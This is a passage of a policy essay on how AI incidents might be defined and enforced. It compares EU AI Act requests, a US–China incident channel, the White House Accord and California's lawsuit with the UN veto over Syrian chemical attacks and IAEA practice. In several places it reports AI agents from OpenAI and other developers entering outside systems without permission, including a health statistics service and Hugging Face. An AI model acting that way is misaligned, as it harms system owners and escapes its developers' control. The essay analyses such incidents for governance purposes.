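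Under the Commission's guidelines, as Christoph summarises them, companies that sign the Code of Practice receive more trust, and the rest should expect more requests for information. This favourable treatment is not selective enforcement in itself, because the Commission announced it beforehand and any developer can sign. But cooperation does seem to have affected who received questions in August. Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The requests about training data went to companies that had stayed out of informal talks. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code and still received two rounds of questions. Signing could still help them if the Commission later has to choose between a fine and a settlement.

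The Commission also faces pressure to act. In May 2026 Christoph made a practical version of the reputation argument above, saying publicly that the Office's first months of enforcement would decide whether developers took the Code seriously. He pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the first duties taking effect. If Bloomberg is right about December or January, the Commission will have moved against OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly the same speed, though that would not show that it took Christoph's advice. The first fine against X, €120 million, came about two years after proceedings opened, which suggests how long the rest of the process may take.

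Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with other developers would be a better test of selective enforcement. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that other companies had also had incidents, and Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Yet she named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the November questions. The Commission may have good reasons to start with them, since their break-ins became public first and the attack on Hugging Face was unusually large. But Meta had not signed the Code as of May 2026, so under the Commission's guidelines it should expect more questions than a signatory. If the Commission announced that it would question every developer whose agent enters an outsider's computer, anyone could check whether it had done so. Under EU case law on published guidelines, the Commission would also have to give reasons for leaving a company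 out.

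## The US–China incident channel and the White House Accord

The European Commission can choose when to act, but a statute lists its powers. Two agreements on AI incidents that the American government made in September 2026 specify much less. At a summit in Washington that ended on 25 September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for the United States and China to tell each other about such incidents. Four days later, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to control and audit their most advanced models. Neither agreement sets a threshold for action or names a body to judge compliance.

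### What the two governments wrote

The Chinese text is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). It establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and says the countries will set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is almost the same, judging by the passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But it uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. It also says both leaders agreed to use this term, which the Chinese list does not mention.

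Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text does not define an incident. The Chinese text does not define one either. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements also do not specify who would staff the line or what either side should do after an alert.

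Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the talks for Washington, has described the incidents in two ways. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. By November he was speaking of serious incidents involving a country's own models. An agent that accidentally shut down one hospital would probably meet the second description but not the first. The second description also relies on the country whose model caused the incident to report it. A country that finds an unknown agent in its power grid has the greatest need for an answer but may not know whose agent it is.

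The two governments have no higher body to take a dispute to, and they disagree about whether there should be one. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play the central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). For now, each country decides for itself whether it has something to report.

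### The November talks

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must stay under human control. The next day Bessent announced a further agreement, on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These thresholds differ, since a drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first but perhaps not the second. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes,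 so no text shows which version the presidents meant.

The dialogue seems to have been a separate event. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November. It is unclear whether the round went ahead, and neither government is known to have announced a threshold since.

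### What might trigger a call

Analysts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA suggested several triggers, partly by predicting what the two governments could accept. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

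In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. The table shows how far the triggers differ by applying them to a hypothetical version of this break-in at a Chinese service and to a more harmful accident.

| Trigger | Break-in at a statistics service, no patient records reached | AI-driven cyberattack accidentally shuts down a hospital |
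|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access | Call | Call |
| Chan: serious harm | Probably no call | Call |
| Sisson: type of incident and systems affected | An accident, below the leaders' level | An accident, for the leaders if a hospital is critical enough |

Triolo's trigger is the closest to a rule, because officials can usually check whether an agent had permission. It would also cover near misses, which Chan's would leave out. But read literally, its phrase "in either country" would have obliged the United States to tell China about the attack on Hugging Face, in which one American company's agents entered another's systems. Few governments would want to share their own companies' security failures with a rival. A version limited to systems in the other country would be easier to accept.

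### One red line or several levels

Liu Chong, a Chinese scholar of international security, has argued for graded levels of response instead of one fixed red line. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that the channel would need, among other things, a system for classifying incidents, contact points and emergency procedures. A single red line leaves lesser incidents unanswered and calls for a drastic response to the rest, which a government may not want to carry out. Grading eases the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, because a body that has threatened only a modest step is less tempted to back down.

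A scale with five levels still has four boundaries, and a country can dispute each of them. Suppose that incidents score from 0 to 100, that all scores are equally common, and that a country can argue any score down by 5 points. With one red line at 50 and a response of severity 12, the country avoids the response in the 5 per cent of incidents that should score between 50 and 55. This reduces the average severity by 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 per incident. With boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80, each adding 3 to the severity, the country can lower the response in 20 per cent of incidents, and the average reduction is again 0.20 × 3 = 0.6.

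In this example, grading produces four times as many disputes and the same amount of leniency. The result changes if contesting a score takes effort and damages credibility. A government that loses 4 this way each time will contest a score to save 12 but not to save 3, so the graded scale would end the disputes. This works only if every step is small. If the first three boundaries add 1 each, for a phone call, a technical report and a joint review, and the last adds 9 for halting a model, the government will still contest the last one.

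Grades also need definitions, and these tend to rely on numerical thresholds. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, use four grades. A leak of personal data counts as "relatively major" above 1 million people, "major" above 10 million and "especially major" above 100 million. Liu's approach therefore creates more thresholds but can lower the stakes at most of them. Its main practical advantage for the United States and China may be that they could agree now on the lowest levels, where a response requires little of them, and keep arguing about the highest.

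### Agreeing first and defining later

Leaving the terms open let the two governments move fast. Bessent disclosed the American proposal for an alert system on 20 September, and the presidents agreed to the channel within a week. Sun argues that such a system requires the two countries only to recognise that they share certain weaknesses, not to trust each other first. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

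Defining "incident" could easily have held up the deal. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model would count as one. Earlier in September, US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of copying the output of American models, which China denies. If the negotiators had tried to answer Wu's question, they would have had to address that dispute as well.

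The US–Soviet hotline offers some evidence that detailed rules can be added after a channel is set up. Washington and Moscow established the hotline in 1963 without listing the events that required a message. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. But unlike the public texts on the AI channel, the 1963 agreement specified the circuits and equipment. The notification rule also took eight years, which is a very long time given how quickly AI changes.

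The objection is that a country can defend its silence after any incident. If an American agent disrupted a Chinese port and Washington waited ten days to call, it could say that the disruption was not serious or that engineers were still establishing the facts. Beijing could not point to a term that Washington had broken. China could defend its own silence in the same way. Even a working line may go unanswered. The Straits Times recalls that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the Pentagon after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

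A fixed threshold would also make both calls and silence more informative. Suppose Beijing finds an American agent in its power grid and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Under open terms, Washington reports 30 of every 100 accidents within a day and falsely reports 10 of every 100 attacks as accidents. If Washington calls, Beijing should put the chance of an accident at 30/(30 + 10), or 75 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance is 70/(70 + 90), or about 44 per cent. If a clear rule raised the share of accidents reported to 90 in 100 and the rate of false reports stayed the same, the chance of an accident would be 90 per cent after a call and 10 per cent after silence.

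Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whose article EconoTimes summarises, warns that without shared criteria a technical event could look like an attack. If a strict rule required notification, an accident that Washington did not know about, and so did not report, would look even more like an attack. Developers sometimes fail to notice what their own agents have done, as Virkkunen said of the companies in the EU's inquiry. For this reason, Triolo argues that both governments would need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents before agreeing on when to tell each other.

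### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord could have created such a duty for the leading American companies, but its reports go to each company's own board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models in training and use for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and keeps the models from entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

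The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not. According to an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the text creates no legal duties and says only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

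The Accord had no deadlines for two months, until the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

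Most of these deadlines work like rules, since anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by December 31. But meeting them shows little about the quality of what the company does, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing and each company writes its own minimum standards. A signatory could meet every deadline with weak controls, or miss one despite excellent controls because it took longer to choose a good auditor.

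### Who would decide that a company had fallen short

Suppose a signatory company's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. The company's own employees may trace the fault, the auditor it pays may criticise the controls, and a committee of its governing board may order repairs. They may all do their jobs honestly, and directors have reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity. But under the Accord, none of them makes a finding of breach that binds the company from outside, and the company faces no penalty if the repairs are never made.

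The obvious outside candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that agreed the dates with the companies. It is assigned to coordinate federal policy and to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October. The report is due around 1 February, just after the last deadline, so the task force could at least use it to name any companies that had missed a deadline, though nothing in the Accord requires this.

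One of its vice-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, has more power as head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. The commission would have to show that a promise was specific enough to mislead people, which is easier for "we will hire an auditor by 31 December" than for "our controls work". It would also have to choose to bring the case, under a president who has said that the industry should police itself.

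The companies also cannot easily punish one another. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If five signatories agreed to stop dealing with the sixth because its audits were poor, they would risk a similar suit.

### California goes to court

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Unlike the Accord, the lawsuit leaves the decision to a court that neither side controls, and OpenAI cannot end the case by judging its own repairs sufficient.

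Foreseeable harm and inadequate safeguards are concepts from general law, especially negligence, under which a court decides afterwards how much care was reasonable. California also has a specific law, SB 53, which lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to report a critical safety incident or departs from its own published safety framework. The same facts could support a claim under either law, so the allegation about safeguards does not by itself show which one the state is relying on. At trial, a negligence claim would require evidence of what a careful developer does, while under SB 53 the court could compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's own framework.

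California's attorney general had discretion too. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models, but the state chose to sue OpenAI, whose attack was unusually large. Suing has some downside for California, because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco. But once the case is in court, the judge has to apply the law to evidence that both sides can challenge, and other developers can read the ruling.

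Cases like this may eventually give the Accord some force. American courts often treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. If six leading developers hire outside auditors, a seventh that does not will find it harder to argue that it was careful, and so will a signatory that ignored its auditor. This would not help California much with the Hugging Face attack, which happened two months before the companies signed.

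## The UN Security Council and chemical attacks in Syria

The incident channel and the Accord leave each country or company to judge itself. The UN Security Council can judge others and impose sanctions or authorise war, and its decisions bind every UN member. But it chooses when to use these powers, and any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. After chemical attacks in Syria, Russia repeatedly blocked action against its ally. Other states then gave the job of identifying the attackers to a body where Russia had no veto.

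### Article 39 and the veto

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these terms, and no court routinely reviews how the Council applies them. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to the peace, but it has also ignored long civil wars.

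The Council has 15 members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and ten are elected for two-year terms. Under Article 27(3), a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Procedural decisions, such as putting a conflict on the agenda, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed.

Article 27(3) also contains a rule against judging one's own case. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but the rule doesn't cover votes on sanctions or force. Members have largely ignored the rule even where it applies. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and a scholar's count of 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. The Council would have to decide who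 is party to a dispute, and it rarely tries to.

### A threat that needed a second vote

In August 2013 a sarin attack on a suburb of Damascus killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by some counts. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to hand over its stockpile, under American and Russian pressure and to avoid Western airstrikes (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, was to verify that the stockpile was destroyed.

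The Security Council backed the plan in resolution 2118, with all 15 members in favour. It determined that the use of chemical weapons anywhere threatens international peace, according to the United Nations' *Security Council requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013). Article 39 leaves the Council to decide whether a situation threatens peace, and the resolution decided this in advance for chemical weapons. According to the passage printed by the news site Rappler, the Council also decided that it would "impose measures under Chapter VII", the part of the Charter on sanctions and force, if Syria did not comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons.

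The wording resembled a rule, with a trigger and a consequence, but it named no measure, set no deadline and assigned nobody to decide whether a breach had occurred. Any sanctions would need a new resolution, which Russia could veto. The Council had announced a policy but would have to decide again after a breach whether to carry it out, much like the government that promises not to build dams.

Two years later the Council adopted the opposite default for Iran. If a party to the 2015 nuclear deal complained of serious non-performance, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto a resolution to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025, over Russian and Chinese objections. Russia would probably have refused to vote for resolution 2118 if it had contained a similar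 clause, because Russia would have lost its power to protect Syria.

### The investigators and five vetoes

OPCW inspectors could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon in Syria, but at first they had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. In 2016 its investigators blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack.

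This was the breach described in resolution 2118. France, Britain and the United States proposed sanctions on Syrian officials and organisations and a ban on supplying the government with helicopters. Russia and China vetoed the draft resolution in February 2017. On 4 April a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun killed at least 87 people. Russia vetoed a resolution that condemned the attack and demanded that Syria cooperate with investigators. Three more vetoes that autumn ended the investigation.

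| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Sanctions for the chlorine attacks | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 April | Condemn the Khan Sheikhoun attack | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 October | Renew the investigators' mandate for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November | Renew it for a year, revised American text | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 November | Extend it by 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 |

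All five proposals had the nine votes they needed and would have passed without the veto. Russia vetoed renewal of the investigators' mandate in October, saying the Council should read their next report first. The report arrived two days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Panel Cites Syrian Regime in Sarin Attack*. The investigators wrote that they were "confident" of the Syrian government's responsibility for Khan Sheikhoun, according to RFE/RL (2017). Russia vetoed renewal twice more after the report arrived.

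Syria dismissed the findings as written on American instructions. Russia objected more specifically that the investigators had never visited Khan Sheikhoun, which they considered too dangerous. This weakened the evidence, but it was a reason to give the investigators better access rather than shut them down. Their record also counts against the charge of bias, since they blamed Islamic State for two of the six attacks they attributed.

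### Moving attribution to The Hague

Britain next asked the members of the OPCW, where no country has a veto, to let the organisation's own staff name the attackers. If members can't reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies conflict and arms, members defeated five amendments before passing the British proposal on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

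The OPCW's Technical Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team. The team could examine cases that the earlier investigators had not reported on and in which OPCW inspectors had found that an attack had occurred or had probably occurred. AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018) quotes Russia's objection that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW". The objection had some basis, because the convention's drafters had given the inspectors no general power to assign blame, and the members were extending the inspectors' role by a vote that a large minority did not support. But a proposal to curb the new power, backed by Russia's allies, failed by 82 votes to 30 in November 2018, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

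In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Latamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved, disclose any others and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the full membership voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office. Quinn and Masterson (2021) report in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that this was the first such suspension in the organisation's history.

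| OPCW vote | For | Against | Abstained | Support, ignoring abstentions | Support, counting abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to name attackers, 2018 | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% | 62% |
| Suspension of Syria's rights, 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% | 64% |

Both proposals would have failed if abstentions had counted as votes against, as they do when the EU's Scientific Panel votes on an alert. Because they did not, a country that wanted to offend neither Russia nor the West could abstain without helping Russia. Designers of an AI body may focus on the required majority and overlook how abstentions are counted, which mattered just as much in this case.

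The new route was slow and its penalty mild. The suspension came more than four years after the Latamenah attacks, and i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it "largely symbolic". Syria remained a member and was still bound by its obligations. The OPCW could have referred the case to the Security Council, but Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights* explains that this offered little because Russia and China could veto any action that followed. The change therefore removed the veto over findings of breach, but not over the strongest measures.

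Voting to suspend Syria also had a drawback for the organisation, because it made disagreement among members more visible. They had usually decided by consensus, and Russia complained in the Security Council that the West had abandoned the practice. But requiring consensus in this case would have let Syria veto its own suspension.

Separating attribution from punishment could be useful for AI incidents even if governments never agree on sanctions. Technical staff could establish, for example, whose AI agent had entered a hospital's network and publish the evidence, while governments decided how to respond. But the staff would need the developer's logs, whereas investigators of a chemical attack can examine victims, soil and bomb fragments themselves.

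### Lifting the penalty before Syria met the conditions

Under the terms of its 2021 suspension, Syria would regain its rights when the OPCW's director-general reported that it had completed all the measures required in 2020. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors into sites and handed over documents. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, which supported OPCW staff's claims since 2014 that Assad's government was withholding information. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, while the OPCW suspected about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

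On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, but Abdulghany (2026) points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues raised by OPCW staff were still open at the end of June. The previous November, the full membership had authorised the Executive Council to decide on the basis of "any progress made" and declared that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025).

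Members overrode the old criterion relatively openly, replacing it through a recorded decision instead of pretending that Syria had met it. They had a good reason, because the officials who had obstructed the inspectors were gone and continued punishment might have discouraged their successors from cooperating. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

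The "no precedent" clause is harder to defend, because it left members free to treat the next similar case differently. The day before the vote, the United States announced that it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Sixty-seven countries sponsored the restoration, so the timing does not show that American policy decided the matter. But a future government less popular in Washington could make the same reforms and have no published standard to rely on.

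### Conflicts that never reach a vote

Statistics help show which conflicts powerful members keep off the Council's agenda, which is harder to see than how often they use the veto. Binder and Golub (2020), in *Civil conflict and agenda-setting speed in the United Nations Security Council*, studied 276 episodes of civil conflict between 1990 and the end of 2016. They measured the time from when each conflict was killing at least 25 people a year until the Council held a formal meeting on it. The Council held such meetings on just under 30 per cent of the episodes, after an average of a little over three years.

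They used a Cox model, a statistical method developed for survival times in medicine. In its basic form the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where h(t) is the rate at which conflicts reach the agenda at time t, among those that have not yet done so. The baseline h₀(t) can take any shape, each x is a characteristic of the conflict, and each β measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the rate. Some of the main results were:

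| Characteristic of the conflict | Change in the rate |
|---|---|
| Country is allied to two or more permanent members | About 70% lower |
| Country borders a permanent member | 80% lower |
| Permanent members' arms supplies are one standard deviation higher | 89% lower |
| 212 more civilian deaths in a year | About 67% higher |
| Country is allied to four or more elected members | 214% higher |
| Country borders an elected member | 40% lower |

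Bordering a permanent member has a coefficient of β = −1.621, and every 100 civilian deaths have β = 0.254 in the same model. The ratio is about 6.4, so by this rough comparison, a conflict bordering a permanent member would need about 640 more civilian deaths in a year to reach the agenda as fast as an otherwise similar conflict elsewhere.

The veto does not apply to the agenda, so permanent members seem to slow discussion through their wider influence, perhaps because other members see little point in raising a matter that a veto will later block. Abolishing the formal veto might therefore remove only part of their advantage. Elected members also influence the agenda. They seem to want the UN's help with an ally's war but prefer to keep the UN out of wars on their own borders.

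The study is observational, so countries near Russia or China may differ from others in ways the model misses. Frederking and Patane, in *Legitimacy and the UN Security Council Agenda*, counted how many meetings each conflict received and reached a more favourable view of the Council. The most severe conflicts received the most meetings, while permanent members' trade and arms sales had no significant effect. Both results could be true if powerful members mainly influence whether a conflict gets onto the agenda, and severity determines how much time it gets afterwards.

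Studies disagree more sharply about how division among members affects the Council's agenda. Binder and Golub found that conflicts reached the agenda more slowly when members' overall UN voting records were further apart. *Selective attention*, a study of 1989–2019, found that conflicts on which members had divergent interests were more likely to reach it. General division may slow the Council's work even though a dispute over one war gives a member reason to raise it. Syria fits the second pattern, since the Council discussed it at dozens of meetings.

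### A debate after every veto

Since April 2022, a veto has had one automatic consequence, a debate in the UN General Assembly. *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), better known as resolution 76/262, requires the Assembly's president to convene the debate within ten working days, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the same situation. All UN members can speak. The resolution puts the vetoing state near the front of the speakers' list but does not require it to explain its veto, although every vetoing state has chosen to speak.

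Resolution 76/262 applies to every veto, so deciding when it is triggered takes almost no judgement. Earlier initiatives called for permanent members to refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, which would have meant arguing each time about what counted as one. France and Britain are the only permanent members to support the broader of these pledges. The Assembly adopted Resolution 76/262 without a vote.

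Britain, France and the United States, which hold vetoes themselves, sponsored the rule that the General Assembly must debate each veto. Security Council Report suggests that the rule placed little burden on them because Russia had just invaded Ukraine, Britain and France had not cast a veto since 1989, and the Assembly already debated Israel and the Palestinians, the subject of many American vetoes. Powerful states may accept a strict rule more readily when they expect it to inconvenience other states.

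The rule has worked in the narrow sense that the debates take place. Delegates counted 17 meetings after 17 vetoes, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Delegates Demand Overhaul of Security Council Veto*. Security Council Report lists 13 debates up to the end of 2025, excluding emergency sessions. None of the debates has led the Assembly to adopt a resolution in response, according to United Nations University, although some emergency sessions have.

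There is no sign that the prospect of a General Assembly debate deters vetoes. In 2024 permanent members blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza gave them more to disagree about, so the rule may still have some effect, but any effect is too small to see against that background. Supporters can point to July 2022, when the Council renewed cross-border aid to Syria after a Russian veto. Denmark credited pressure from the elected members. The Council agreed to this before the Assembly's debate, so only the expectation of one could have helped.

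An AI body could easily adopt the mechanism by requiring a public session whenever a member blocks an investigation. That would make selective enforcement easier to spot, but it would do less to change the behaviour of a government willing to defend its position in public, as Russia has been throughout.

### Testing the case for the veto

The best defence of the veto is that an organisation that can outvote a great power will either lose it as a member or end up at war with it. This defence starts from the history of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which the United States never joined and which let any member of its Council block action. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, the great powers argued that nobody could expect them to accept a duty to act, perhaps with their own armies, on a decision they had opposed. The American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft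 Charter to show delegates that defeating the veto would mean losing the Charter.

Without the veto, a Security Council majority could have ordered military action against Assad and risked war with Russia, whose forces had been fighting in Syria since September 2015. The veto probably also helped in 2013. Russia could support resolution 2118 knowing that it would have a say in whatever followed, and Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical agents. A stricter text might have led to no agreement and left those weapons with Assad.

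The defence is much weaker for the measures Russia vetoed in 2017. Asset freezes, a ban on helicopters and another year of investigation would not have led to fighting between Russia and other Council members. It is uncertain whether the sanctions would have saved anyone, because Syria was already under American and European sanctions. But the Latamenah attacks began less than a month after the February veto, and the Khan Sheikhoun attack came within five weeks of it.

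The veto also did not keep other great powers from using force. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, days after Khan Sheikhoun, and struck again with Britain and France a year later, after another chemical attack. The Council authorised neither strike. The United States warned Russia before the 2017 strike, and the two countries' forces avoided a clash by communicating directly.

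Russia lost the votes of 2018 and 2021 in The Hague but remained in the OPCW, which also tests the claim that great powers leave when they lose. But the organisation cannot order sanctions or war, so staying did Russia far less harm than defeat in the Security Council might have. The comparison supports a veto over force more strongly than it supports a veto over investigation. The United States and China might well demand a veto before joining an AI body that could halt their developers' work, but a body that only established the facts of an incident could try to do without one.

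## The International Atomic Energy Agency and findings of non-compliance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and some proposals for an international AI agency use it as a model. No country has a veto on its Board of Governors. If the Board finds a country in breach, the IAEA's Statute requires it to report that country to the UN Security Council. In practice, the Board has decided case by case whether to make a finding, and it has twice found Iran in breach and then put off the report.

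### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to sign a safeguards agreement with the Agency. They declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations. Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute, reprinted in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015), covers non-compliance. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, the head of the Agency's staff, who "shall thereupon" pass the report to the 35-country Board. The Board "shall" call on the country to correct any non-compliance it finds, and "shall" report it to all the Agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

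The Statute does not define non-compliance or give the Board criteria for finding it, as an Arms Control Association article points out. Sending in a form late and hiding an enrichment plant are both failures to comply, so officials filter the cases. An inspector's concern passes through a section head, a division director and the deputy head for safeguards before it reaches the Director General, who may try to settle it privately with the country. Since 2003 the staff have not felt bound to use the word "non-compliance". They report "breaches", "failures" or "a matter of serious concern", and the Board decides whether these are non-compliance.

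The Agency uses numerical thresholds to guide its inspections, but they do not decide findings of non-compliance. A gap in a country's records becomes an "anomaly" once it involves a "significant quantity", which is roughly what a first bomb would need (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). Staff can also take smaller gaps seriously. In 1993 North Korea's figures were out by 60 grams, less than the 100 grams a gap must normally exceed to count as a discrepancy. After some argument, the staff told the Director General anyway, partly because North Korea had been evasive. If they had applied the threshold strictly, they would have overlooked an early sign of one of the most serious cases in the Agency's history.

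Safeguards agreements give the Board more discretion over reporting than the Statute does. Under Article 19 of the standard agreement, the Board "may" report a country if the Agency cannot verify that the country has not diverted material. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that reporting is still compulsory, because the Statute uses "shall". That argument is hard to dispute once the Board has formally found non-compliance under Article XII.C. But nothing obliges the Board to make the finding, and the Statute sets no deadline for the report.

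### Five countries with undeclared nuclear work

Between 2004 and 2011 the Board dealt with five countries that had failed to declare nuclear work. Findlay describes all five cases.

| Country | Undeclared work | Cooperation | Support on the Board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2004 | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | Good, after earlier refusals | The United States, its ally, opposed referral | No finding, no vote |
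| Egypt, 2005 | Uranium conversion, irradiation and reprocessing work, some of it 40 years old | Good, after some delay | A leading non-aligned state and a partner of the United States | No finding, no vote |
| Libya, 2004 | Enrichment programme, weapon design documents | Very good | The United States and Britain had negotiated its disarmament | Finding, reported for information only, apparently without a vote |
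| Iran, 2005–06 | Large enrichment programme, plutonium experiments | Mixed | Russia and China at first opposed referral | Finding by 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, referral by 27 to 3 with 5 |
| Syria, 2011 | A building that was "very likely" a reactor | Poor | Russia and China voted against | Finding and referral by 17 to 6 with 11 abstentions |

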